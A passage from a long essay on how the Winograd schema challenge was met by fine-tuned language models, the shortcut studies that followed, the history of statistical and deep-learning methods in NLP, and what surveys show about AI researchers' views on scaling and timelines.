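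The researchers then gave the fine-tuned model the original 273 sentences:

| System | Pronoun questions used in training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | none | 50% |
| Trinh and Le's models | none | 63.8% |
| GPT-2 | none | 70.7% |
| BERT | a student-written set | 72.5% |
| RoBERTa | the same student-written set | 83.1% |
| RoBERTa | WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| People (two studies) | none | 92.1% and 96.5% |

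Switching from BERT to RoBERTa added nearly eleven points, mostly because RoBERTa was trained longer and on more text. The two models had much the same design, and neither was given a rule about containers. RoBERTa then scored seven points higher when trained on WinoGrande than it had when trained on the students' questions.

It is less clear what RoBERTa learned from fine-tuning. It scored 74.7% on WinoGrande's test after fine-tuning on about 10,000 unfiltered questions, but stayed at chance after fine-tuning on about 9,000 filtered ones. It may have learned shortcuts from the easy questions, or it may have needed easy questions to learn what the task was. Fine-tuning on WinoGrande also raised its score from 86.4% to 90.6% on a different task, choosing the likely cause or effect of an event. Sakaguchi and colleagues warned that this gain might show only that the other tests had shortcuts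 too.

### The warnings and the verdict

Several researchers had expected something like this. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who later wrote the essay on Google Translate, emailed Davis that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. He admired Winograd's example but saw it as one type among thousands. That April, Eduard Hovy, who had worked on knowledge-based translation, told Morgenstern that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. In 2012 Craig Boutilier asked the designers whether a system's success would by itself convince them that it was intelligent. Dan Weld argued in 2015 that researchers would find ways to game any narrow test.

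Hovy's prediction came true almost literally, since Kocijan was a graduate student. Hofstadter was only partly right about the method. He expected engineers to invent tricks for this one kind of ambiguity, but GPT-2 scored 70.7% without such tricks, and the later systems added fairly ordinary fine-tuning to models trained on general text.

Kocijan and colleagues, who include the challenge's designers Davis and Morgenstern as well as Gary Marcus, but not Levesque, concede that solving Winograd schemas is no surrogate for commonsense reasoning, "let alone for intelligence". The designers had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun means, machines would have to as well. A fine-tuned model might "know" that small objects fit in large containers when it has to choose what a pronoun refers to, but be unable to use this for anything else. The schemas also cover too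 little of commonsense reasoning. Only one involves reasoning about what someone knows of another person's beliefs, and none has a pronoun for something the text never names, as in "I went to the hospital but they sent me home."

### Looking for shortcuts

Researchers could test the verdict. If the models relied on shortcuts, small changes that make no difference to a person should make them fail.

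Trichelair and colleagues swapped the names in sentences where this was possible. When Ann asks Mary what time the library closes because "she" had forgotten, "she" is Ann, so swapping the names should change the answer to Mary. The models' scores fell after the swap. The same group found that 37 of the 273 sentences broke Levesque's fifth condition. In one of them, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired, but people talk about repairing roofs far more often than trees.

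Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, retrained the RoBERTa model from WinoGrande and gave it a point only if it got both twins right. Under this rule, its score on the original schemas fell from 89.7% to 79.4%, while guessing would get 25%. The 28 sentences it got wrong came from 28 different pairs, so in each of those pairs it must have chosen the same noun both times, even though the special word had changed. In the other 108 pairs, it changed its answer when the word changed, which a fixed preference for one noun could not explain.

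Leaving out the 37 suspect sentences barely affected the model's score, but subtler clues remained. When Elazar and colleagues deleted both nouns from each sentence and still asked the model to choose between them, it got both twins right in 40% of pairs. With only the last part of the sentence, such as "because it is too large", it got both right in 34%. They treat any score above 25% as suspicious because people shouldn't be able to answer such incomplete questions. But people could probably answer some of them using common sense. Someone who reads that something "doesn't fit into" something else because it is too large, and has to choose between a trophy and a suitcase, would probably say the trophy.

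Elazar and colleagues also tested models without fine-tuning. They replaced the pronoun with the correct noun, hid the word that differed between the twin sentences, and had the model choose between the two options, such as "large" and "small". The best model got both twins right in 58% of the original Winograd pairs, but no model did better than guessing on WinoGrande. They concluded that the models had learned most of their apparent common sense from fine-tuning. However, WinoGrande's filter had removed the questions that were easiest for RoBERTa, so the rest were bound to be difficult for RoBERTa and similar models.

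Larger models have since undermined that conclusion. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande after seeing only a few examples in its prompt, well above RoBERTa's score after training on 41,000. Memorisation is unlikely to explain GPT-4's result, because OpenAI found less than 1% of a sample of the questions in its training data. Memorisation is a serious problem for the original schemas, however, 58% of which appear in one public collection of training text, according to *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025).

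Gevers and colleagues also reworded the WinoGrande questions. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model from 2023, fell from 78% to 70%, and every other model they tested also scored lower. Part of the drop may be due to the scoring method, because the rewording put the missing noun at the end of the sentence. The researchers therefore had to compare the probabilities of the nouns themselves, which Trinh and Le had found less reliable.

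Results on ordinary text support the designers more. *Solving the Challenge Set without Solving the Task* (Porada, 2024) found that language models that do well on Winograd schemas do relatively poorly on some pronouns in real documents, including ones that researchers had considered easier. However, Porada's later thesis, *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2025), points out that collections of such documents differ in what they count as referring to the same thing. A model may therefore lose points for not following a convention it was never given.

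### Current models

The claim that the schemas can't stand in for common sense in general still holds for small and medium-sized models. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Gevers and Daelemans, 2026) tested 23 open models on four standard commonsense tests, including WinoGrande, and on eight other tasks that also require unstated knowledge. High scores on the standard tests reliably predicted success on only two of the eight, which involved tracking people's false beliefs and following physical changes in a story. For models from an unfamiliar family, the scores didn't help predict whether a model could recognise sarcasm. No individual link remained statistically significant after controlling for each model's size, family and scores on unrelated tests, though with only 23 models the study could easily have missed a real one. The largest model had 72 billion parameters, and none was among the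 leading models of 2026.

Leading models have made it harder to defend the designers' broader claim that machines still lacked common sense. SimpleBench is a set of 213 multiple-choice questions about space, time, social situations and verbal traps. Its makers chose questions that were fairly easy for people but difficult for the models of the time, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. Nine people averaged 83.7%. On SimpleBench's own leaderboard, OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 41.7%, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 76.4%. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko, who writes a newsletter tracking AI leaderboards. Its successor, Fable 5.1, was at 86.6% in September, according to Tabbit's *SimpleBench* (2026).

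That is above the human average, but each of the nine people answered only 25 questions, so the true human average could easily be five points higher or lower. The most one can say is that the best models now do about as well as people on this test.

Researchers can still find simple questions that leading models get wrong. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) collects 100 of them, grouped by the kind of mistake they provoke. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, even though the customer has to bring the car. In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 80.3% and got 74% of the questions right every time. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 39.7%.

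McCarthy's 1959 program wouldn't have made this mistake, because its statements recorded where the car was and walking moves only the person. But someone would first have had to translate the question into logic and recognise that the goal was to move the car, which is the part the models get wrong. Tang thinks the models have the necessary knowledge but fail to use it, much as translation models can fail to account for the fact that the holders of a men's record are men.

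Tang chose questions that exploit known weaknesses, so the scores don't measure how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. There was also no formal human comparison, and some answers are less obvious than they should be. One question asks whether someone whose internet connection is down should google the problem or call the provider. The official answer is to call, but many people would google it on their phone.

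Other recent tests repeat the older experiments on newer models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 answered 95 of 100 questions correctly on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, but only 79 after the researchers added typing errors. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) applies something like the twin rule to logic puzzles, giving credit only if a model answers every rewording of a question correctly. GPT-5.4's score fell from 98.9% to 86.6%, about as many points as RoBERTa had lost on the schemas. But the score of o4-mini, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, fell only from 98.6% to 96.9%, so not all language models are this inconsistent.

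In December 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models get easy questions right every time. Rojas (2026) reported in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4%. People also make mistakes when they answer the same simple question repeatedly, but a machine that gets a few easy questions in a hundred wrong can still cause trouble if it answers millions.

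### A bad test or a moved bar?

The designers' change of mind looks like the AI effect. They had offered the schemas as a better test of intelligence than Turing's, and said that any score clearly above 50% would be a significant step towards understanding. When machines scored 90%, the designers decided that the test measured something else. They also came to doubt that any set of short questions of one simple kind could test common sense. They suggested no longer requiring a clear-cut score, which makes it harder to show that a sceptic is wrong.

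But they had good reasons. Hofstadter, Hovy, Boutilier and Weld had raised their objections before any machine did well, so they weren't making excuses after the fact. The experiments with swapped names and twin sentences then found real faults. The designers also blamed their own reasoning and acknowledged that the challenge, as they had set it, had largely been met. Their verdict fits the system that scored 90.1%, which could choose between two nouns but couldn't hold a conversation or do a physical task such as packing a suitcase.

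It fits current models less well. Kocijan and colleagues suggested better tests, such as answering open questions about a long document, explaining an answer, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do all of these, though not always reliably. Someone who accepted those proposals in 2022 should count this as substantial progress on common sense. Marcus, who has long argued that such models need built-in structure, could reply that mistakes like the one about the rental car show how unreliable that progress is.

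The designers may also have conceded too much. By 2022 they thought they had been wrong to believe that solving the schemas would lead to machines capable of tasks that only people could do. RoBERTa was not such a machine, but its method, training a transformer on ever more text, soon produced models that could write programs and answer questions on almost any subject. Although RoBERTa's high scores on the schemas were poor evidence that it had common sense, they were better evidence that its method was worth scaling up.

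## What researchers published and worked on

Google released BERT, the model on which RoBERTa was based, in 2018. In 2021, 46.7% of papers in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of research on computers and language, cited it. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) found only two other works cited by more than a fifth of the papers in any year. Researchers had clearly changed what they worked on. It is harder to tell whether they had changed their minds about language or intelligence, because people cite BERT when they use it, criticise it or compare something else with it.

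### The statistical turn in 12,500 papers

An earlier change, from hand-written grammars to statistics, is easier to trace because more time has passed. In *Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models*, Hall, Jurafsky and Manning (2008) analysed trends from 1978 to 2006 in about 12,500 papers from the same archive. They used the historian of science Thomas Kuhn's idea that scientists who come to see their subject differently also start to describe it in different words.

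Their program, a topic model, ignores word order and looks for groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. One group included "model", "probability", "corpus" and "distribution", and the researchers labelled it "probabilistic models". The program describes each paper as a mixture of topics, and a topic's share for a year is its average share across that year's papers. If a year had three papers that were 60%, 10% and 20% about probabilistic models, the topic's share would be 30%. The list of topics depends partly on the researchers' judgement. They kept 36 of the first 100 topics the program found, chose starting words for ten more that they thought it had missed, and ran it again.

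Probabilistic models started to become more common around 1988, and statistical translation later overtook older methods. From 1978 to 2001, the share of work on meaning fell steeply. This work included programs for understanding stories and tasks that statistical researchers also worked on, such as choosing the right sense of a word. A change of method therefore doesn't fully explain the fall. But the field was growing, so the number of papers on meaning may not have fallen.

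Hall and his colleagues also looked at the ten papers from 1988 that scored highest on probabilistic models and classification. Three were about speech, and authors who had already published on speech wrote another three. These included the IBM translation paper whose reviewer had complained about the "crude force of computers" and a paper by Kenneth Church. Ten papers are a small sample, but they suggest that statistics entered the field largely through people who already used it elsewhere.

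### Converts and newcomers

In 2012 Jurafsky and two Stanford colleagues used a topic model to identify each author's topics and counted how many people published on each pair of topics each year. They then compared the years and identified four periods: 1980–1988, 1989–1994, 1995–2001 and 2002–2008.

The second period coincides with a series of evaluations sponsored by the US government. In one, programs filled in forms with facts about events described in a text, and only researchers who entered a program could attend the workshop. In another, programs answered spoken questions about flights. Many authors moved from older linguistic topics into these evaluations, and then into statistical work.

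The evaluations also brought in researchers from outside the field. Of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in the archive in 1989, 25 were speech researchers. After the evaluations ended, 16 of them never published there again, but the other nine stayed, mostly by moving from speech to other work on language.

Some people changed their methods and others arrived with new ones, but the study doesn't show how much of the shift came from each group. Growth in the field could produce a large shift by itself. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 people publishing in the archive's venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. If all 715 had stayed and kept writing grammars by hand, and every newcomer had used statistics, 96% of authors in 2022 would have been using statistics without anyone having changed their mind.

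### What DARPA paid for

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) examine why the government started testing programs against each other. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, and searched archives going back to the 1950s. They found that for about three decades DARPA had given a few leading AI laboratories large grants with few conditions. Its programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, the managers relied partly on how nervous a speaker seemed and how the other grant holders reacted.

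By 1985 AI had a reputation for broken promises, and Allen Sears, a manager at DARPA, had only a small budget for speech recognition. He proposed a competition in which every team would transcribe the same unfamiliar recordings. The team that got the most words right would get the grant, and all the teams would have to share their methods. In the first contest, in 1987, a statistical system from the company BBN, based on a hidden Markov model, narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical system won easily. John Makhoul, who helped build it, recalled that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

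This makes it hard to tell how much of the change came from evidence and how much from money. The contests were a fair reason to think better of statistical methods, but they also decided who got paid, so a researcher who was not persuaded still had a reason to switch. They also rewarded only one kind of success, so a theory of how listeners use meaning earned nothing unless it increased the number of correct words.

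Benchmarks, which are shared tests with a public score, spread from speech to the rest of AI. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also credits DARPA with the authority and money to make them the norm. Senior researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that the pressure increased after 2001, when a new DARPA director, Anthony Tether, began to demand results every year. One summed up the new attitude as "show me the metrics". Some regretted this and blamed it for the neglect of neural networks until about 2011. Others said it had freed the field from elegant ideas that didn't work.

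If the complaint about neural networks is right, poor benchmark scores held them back before good scores helped promote them, so benchmarks had no lasting bias towards the methods that eventually won. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson says deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, carried a stigma. He thinks minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that everyone understood, and that without those results the field might still not have accepted deep learning.

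Benchmark scores were open to doubt because machine learning researchers put their test data on the internet. Statisticians advise keeping test data locked away, since people who can see it may tune their systems to it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* says that benchmarks "shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did".

### Computing, software and jobs

Koch and Peterson also searched 90,000 papers published at 14 leading venues between 1993 and 2018 for words associated with five approaches to AI. Work on deep learning rose sharply in 2013, while work on the other approaches stayed roughly level and so became a smaller share of a growing field. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of researchers' careers during the shift to deep learning, also treats 2013 as the year the shift began.

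AlexNet, a neural network, triggered the shift to deep learning when it won an image recognition contest in 2012 by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, which had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight and 60 million. Its builders could train a network that large because they used graphics chips made for video games. Koch and Peterson conclude that deep learning took over because it could exploit large datasets and cheap parallel computing, and that its rise involved no major intellectual advance.

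They offer this partly as a criticism, but an advocate of scaling could accept all of it. Koch and Peterson say rival methods could not make the same use of the chips or the data. A method that improves with more computation has an advantage, even if nobody had a theory of why the computation would help so much.

Once deep learning was ahead, practical convenience helped keep it there. Researchers told Gururaja and colleagues that they used to write their own programs for every project, but now start from shared software and pretrained models such as BERT. New students once needed six months to get started and now need a few weeks. One interviewee said, "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Another said that papers that break with the dominant approach get bad reviews.

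Funding also shifted from government toward companies. In 2022 the US government spent more than $6 billion on AI research, according to Koch and Peterson, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion. Church, who had by then run language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters". NIST is the US standards agency that had helped run the government's evaluations.

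Some researchers had little choice about changing direction. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 people for an oral history of language research since 2017. One of them, Nazneen Rajani, worked at the AI company Hugging Face when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Soon afterwards, her manager told her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that the rest would either train language models or adapt them to follow instructions. He recommended that she pick one. Someone who read only the team's later publications might mistake this management decision for a change of scientific opinion.

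### Church's pendulum

In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, Church argued that the field alternates between rationalists and empiricists every couple of decades. Rationalists think a language system needs a theory of language built in, while empiricists prefer to learn from data. Empiricists led in the 1950s, rationalists in the 1970s and empiricists again in the 1990s. Church suggested that rationalism might return in the 2010s.

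Part of Church's explanation was that students rebel against their teachers, and the winners stop teaching the losers' objections, so a later generation has to rediscover them. The other part was that the empiricists had retreated to simpler problems. He thought this had been sensible, but that the easy problems would run out. Researchers would then face the problems that Chomsky, Pierce and others had pointed out, and would be badly prepared for them.

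The topic counts partly support him. Work on meaning declined as statistical methods spread. But Hall and his colleagues date the decline from 1978, ten years before the rapid growth in probabilistic models, so statistics probably did not cause all of it.

Church was also right that the easy tasks would run out. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that 2020 was the year when "classification was solved", referring to tasks such as deciding whether a review is favourable. The field then returned to harder problems, such as conversation and answering open questions, but used larger learning systems rather than theories of language. Ellie Pavlick, who attended a 2017 talk to academics by one of the transformer's inventors, said he stressed how little its design owed to any insight about language.

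The generational explanation is no stronger. Rajani, then a student of Ray Mooney at the University of Texas, remembers their reading group discussing the transformer. The students thought it looked like a turning point, but Mooney was unimpressed. If her memory is right, the students were rebelling by going further towards empiricism.

Gururaja and colleagues did find a shorter cycle that lasts a few years. After a new method succeeds, researchers first apply it to every task they can. When that stops producing surprising results, they study the method's faults and look for an alternative. This resembles the cycle Church described, but so far the alternative has been another way of learning from data.

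Church's account describes the years up to 2011 well, but it fits later years badly because critics of the dominant method have not taken over as he predicted. A defender of Church could say that the swing is merely late and point to current discontent. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, attack the field's "growing obsession" with tables of scores, and the linguist Emily Bender told Quanta that she considers the reliance on chatbots a dead end. But the dominant method has had critics in every decade, so their presence now does not show that a swing is under way.

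### Using a method without believing in it

Gururaja and colleagues interviewed 26 researchers between November 2022 and May 2023, as OpenAI was releasing ChatGPT and GPT-4. Many said that other people valued scaling, but few thought highly of it themselves as a research contribution. Some considered it easy work with a predictable result, and one called it "actually a bad way to achieve our goals". A minority disagreed because they thought recent models had gained abilities that earlier scaling had not produced.

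The interviewees worked in a field where nearly half the papers had recently cited a single model, so the gap between practice and opinion was wide. It may have been wider among people who were not interviewed. Gururaja and colleagues found some participants through other people's recommendations and required each to have at least three publications. Only one participant (4%) worked outside the United States. The sample was unlikely to include people who had left the field in disgust, and one interviewee knew linguists who had done so.

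A researcher can also have a good reason to scale without expecting it to lead very far. A senior scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the "path of least resistance". The gains might shrink, but a company could count on some, whereas nobody could predict when an intellectual breakthrough would come.

The people Quanta interviewed had changed their minds to very different degrees. Anna Rogers worked on BERT as a young postdoctoral researcher because everyone else did. "Who am I to say that the field is wrong?" she remembers thinking. She still doesn't believe anyone has solved language. Mooney still thinks the transformer is the wrong model of how language works, but admits he had not realised it could do amazing things with enough data.

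Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, set out to show his colleagues that OpenAI's GPT-3 had only memorised its answers. He gave it logic questions he expected it to fail, but after several tries he had to tell them that it was "much more than a party trick". He changed his mind because of a test he had chosen himself, though only about one model, and his new view fell well short of crediting it with general intelligence.

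As an academic, Sam Bowman checked the results that people submitted to a popular set of language benchmarks, and he noticed that more and more of the improvement came from using old or simple ideas on a larger scale. Most of his colleagues assumed that transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs, but he came to expect "pretty powerful general systems" and later joined Anthropic. The trend across many tasks persuaded him, rather than the solution of any one task that people had thought required general intelligence.

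The speakers gave these recollections in 2025, after language models had proved successful, and some of them worked for companies that sell the models. Hindsight may have made Bowman's early confidence seem firmer than it was, or Potts's scepticism more dramatic. It is less likely to explain the doubts that Rogers and Mooney still hold, since those doubts had become harder to defend by 2025.

Outside AI, the connection between researchers' methods and their beliefs is even weaker. *From inference to prediction* (2026) found that, since 2015, publications using deep learning and AI have grown faster than total scientific output in all four broad domains it covers. Over the same period, publications using linear and logistic regression, the traditional tools for estimating how one thing depends on others, have stagnated or fallen behind. A cardiologist who trains a neural network to read heart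 scans is part of that trend, but may never have considered whether such networks could become generally intelligent.

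## What researchers said in surveys and forecasts

Since 2012, several groups have asked AI researchers directly which methods might produce general intelligence and when it might arrive. Their answers seem to conflict. Between 2022 and 2023, the typical date researchers gave became 13 years earlier. Yet in 2025, about three-quarters of another sample thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence.

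### Cognitive science ahead of neural networks

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a questionnaire that they sent to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013. It concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. They asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to building one, and respondents could tick as many of 17 options as they liked. These are some of the answers from the 170 people who replied:

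| Option | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Integrated cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster computers | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Methods that are completely unknown today | 32.5% |
| Logic-based systems | 21.3% |
| No method will ever contribute | 17.8% |

An integrated cognitive architecture combines parts for memory, perception and reasoning according to a theory of the mind, so it is the clearest example of a special architecture on the list. About four more people chose it than chose neural networks. Hardware and data, which scaling depends on, came close behind. Logic, which McCarthy and Lenat had relied on, was chosen barely half as often as neural networks. These experts had mostly lost faith in logic by 2012, but fewer than half of them chose any one of the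 other approaches.

AlexNet had won its image recognition contest only weeks before the first invitations went out, so few respondents can have worked out what the result meant for the rest of AI.

The sample was also unusual, because two-thirds of the respondents had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted, one on the philosophy of AI and others on general intelligence. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors. The groups still chose much the same approaches, except that 46% of the general intelligence group ticked copying a human brain in software, while none of the most cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list of approaches. They had put that question first partly to make people think about what such a machine would require before guessing when it would arrive.

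### What language researchers believed about each other

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) polled researchers in natural language processing (NLP) for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. Sam Bowman, one of the organisers, had noticed that more and more benchmark progress came from scale. The survey targeted people who had recently published at least two papers at the field's main venues, and 327 of those 6,323 people (about 5%) took part.

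Respondents agreed or disagreed with a series of statements, with no neutral option between "weakly agree" and "weakly disagree". 17% agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to solve any important practical problem in the field, given the computation and data that could exist this century. 50% agreed that representations of language grounded in linguistic theory, such as grammatical structure, would be necessary for "some important real-world problems", and 51% agreed with a similar statement about strong inductive biases designed by experts.

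The statement about scaling was much harder to accept than the one about linguistic theory, so the figures don't show how many researchers favored one approach over the other. Researchers had to reject the scaling statement if they could think of one important problem that scaling would not solve, but they could accept the other if they thought one such problem needed linguistic theory. A researcher who expected scaling to solve 95% of problems and linguistic theory to be necessary for the rest would have disagreed with the first statement and agreed with the second.

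Not all respondents who doubted scaling wanted a special architecture. About 83% rejected the claim for scaling, but only 50% thought linguistic structure was necessary, so roughly a third must have rejected both claims. They may have expected new and better general-purpose learning methods that would not contain a theory of language.

Michael and colleagues also asked people to guess what percentage of respondents would agree with each statement. For the claim about scaling, the average guess was 47%, almost three times the true figure, which was the largest error in the survey.

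Part of that error may be an artefact. Respondents picked one of five ranges, from 0–20% to 80–100%, and the researchers counted each guess as the middle of its range. People who chose at random would have averaged about 50%, and the guesses did vary a lot. But random guesses would also have averaged about 50% on the other statements, and the actual guesses didn't. Respondents underestimated support for linguistic structure, expert-designed biases and the influence of linguistics on future systems by 12 to 19 percentage points each, so they did think their colleagues were keener on scaling, and less keen on theory, than the respondents themselves turned out to be.

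The guesses might also have been more accurate than the survey. Academics made up 73% of respondents, people in the United States were overrepresented, and 37% had heard about the survey on Twitter. If enthusiasts for scaling were too busy or uninterested to reply, the real figure would be higher than 17%. But it would have to be nearly three times as high to match the guesses, and the interviews by Gururaja and colleagues are consistent with the survey.

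Such a false impression can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues worried that young researchers might avoid a topic they thought important because they expected reviewers to dislike it. If that happened, some of the papers that made the field look united behind scaling came from people following a consensus that did not exist.

### Three-quarters doubt that scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) ran the best-known survey on this question for a report on the future of AI research. AAAI (2025) invited its whole community to take part and got 475 responses, though the report's introduction gives no response rate. About two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in academia, 19% did research at companies, and a fifth were students.

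The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up existing AI systems was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Fortune (2025) quotes the question's wording as "scaling up current approaches". Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* described this as a claim about scaling up large language models, which is narrower. Current approaches also include systems that learn by trial and error, as AlphaGo Zero did, and programs that combine learning with search. Someone who thinks language models alone will never be enough might still expect a scaled-up combination of existing methods to succeed.

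In the AAAI survey, 61.8% of respondents who answered questions about reasoning said a system would need to be at least half symbolic to reason like a human. Symbolic methods manipulate explicit statements and rules, as Cyc did. News reports also attributed this view to over 60% of researchers, but AAAI let respondents choose their topics, and only slightly over 55% chose reasoning. The figure therefore represents about 160 people, or a third of everyone who took the survey. People who work on reasoning were probably more likely to choose the topic, since 79% of those who did said it was relevant to their own research.

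The question was also imprecise. The other 38.2% put the minimum at 25% or below, so the survey apparently offered no option between 25% and 50%. Respondents who thought the answer was about 40% had to round, and rounding up would have put them in the majority. It is also unclear how to measure the symbolic share of a system. AlphaGo's programmers wrote its tree search by hand and let its networks learn the rest, and there is no obvious way to calculate what percentage of the resulting system is symbolic.

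The same respondents gave other answers that don't fit well with a strong belief in symbolic methods. Only 23.7% said a process must use a formal system and solver to count as reasoning, and only 37.4% said it must guarantee correct results. Most wanted a combination, with 76.9% rating the integration of learning and reasoning as very important.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey of AI researchers that dealt with policy rather than method. More than half of those who took part favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is weak evidence that fewer researchers now see the current approach as a dead end. People rarely try to stop something they expect to fail, but a researcher could also want to slow down for fear of what existing systems already do.

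### Why the surveys don't form a trend

Someone could take 39.6% for neural networks in 2012–13, 17% for scaling in 2022 and the quarter who didn't doubt it in 2025, and conclude that support for learning at scale fell and then partly recovered. The surveys can't support that, or any other trend:

| | Müller and Bostrom | Michael and colleagues | AAAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2012–13 | 2022 | Published in 2025 |
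| Who answered | Mostly people who attended conferences on the theory of AI or on general intelligence | Active researchers in language processing | The AAAI community |
| Respondents | 170 (31% of those invited) | 327 (5% of the target group) | 475 |
| Goal in the question | A machine that can do most jobs | Solving any important problem in language processing | General intelligence |
| Claim about the method | It might contribute the most | It will be enough | It is likely to be enough |
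| Form of answer | Tick any of 17 options | Agree or disagree | Rate how likely it is |

A researcher could have always thought that neural networks are the most promising approach but that general intelligence will also require an idea nobody has had yet. This researcher would choose "neural networks" in the first survey, reject the claim about scaling in the second, and answer "unlikely" in the third. If the three surveys were read as a trend, these answers would look like a loss of confidence, even though the researcher's view never changed.

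Even within one survey, the same people can look like believers or sceptics depending on how a question is worded. Michael and colleagues found that 57% of respondents thought recent large-scale models were "significant steps" towards general intelligence. Only 17% thought scaling would solve everything even in language processing, so at least 40% must have seen scaled-up models as real progress without believing that scaling was enough.

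### The date stood still, then jumped

Surveys about dates are easier to compare because the research group AI Impacts has repeated its questions. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and reports in *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) that almost all the questions in the last one match the earlier two. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey as the largest of its kind, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues.

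The main question is when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, a far higher standard than Müller and Bostrom's. In 2016, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines meeting it by 2061. That date moved to 2060 in the 2022 forecast and to 2047 in the 2023 forecast.

Microsoft's claims of human parity in speech recognition and translation, AlphaGo Zero, and the system that scored 90% on the Winograd schemas all came between the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Over those six years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 38, so the forecast date moved only one year earlier. This suggests that progress was roughly as fast as researchers had expected in 2016.

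Their forecasts for single tasks support this. In 2016 the respondents expected machines to translate about as well as a fluent amateur by 2024, which was about right or perhaps a little late. They expected machines that could do everything nearly four decades after that. So most of them no longer thought translation was AI-complete, at least at that level, and they had little to revise when machines managed it. They also expected machines to write good high-school essays by about 2026, but language models did this several years earlier.

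The jump came after ChatGPT and GPT-4, which each combined many abilities in one system. The surveys had no question about why people had changed their dates, and different people answered each year, so some of the shift may be due to who replied. But 13 years is a large change, given that the answer had hardly moved in the previous six years.

### How soft the dates are

Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. To produce a single date such as 2047, analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Both steps require judgement.

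Suppose three researchers put the chance that the machine will exist by 2040 at 90%, 45% and 15% (the numbers are invented). The average is 50%, so the combined date, meaning the year the chance reaches 50%, is 2040. The median is only 45%, so an analyst who used it would get a later date. The choice between average and median matters most when people disagree as much as AI researchers do.

The wording of the question matters even more. Some respondents give the year by which they think an event has a given chance of happening, while others give the chance that it will happen within a given number of years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted and people checked, puts the effect of such differences at 10 to 15 years. That is as large as the shift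 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Wording can't explain that shift, because it was nearly the same in both surveys, but its effect makes the 2047 forecast a poor guide to what any researcher firmly believes.

A second survey question was when machines could take over every occupation. The date moved from 2164 to 2116, still 69 years later than the date for every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that this question also involves putting the machines to work in the economy. However, the survey's instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to name an occupation they could not do. Many respondents had probably never worked out how the two answers fit together.

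### Asking the same people again

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids one of these problems by surveying the same people repeatedly. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI experts, members of the public, and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events).

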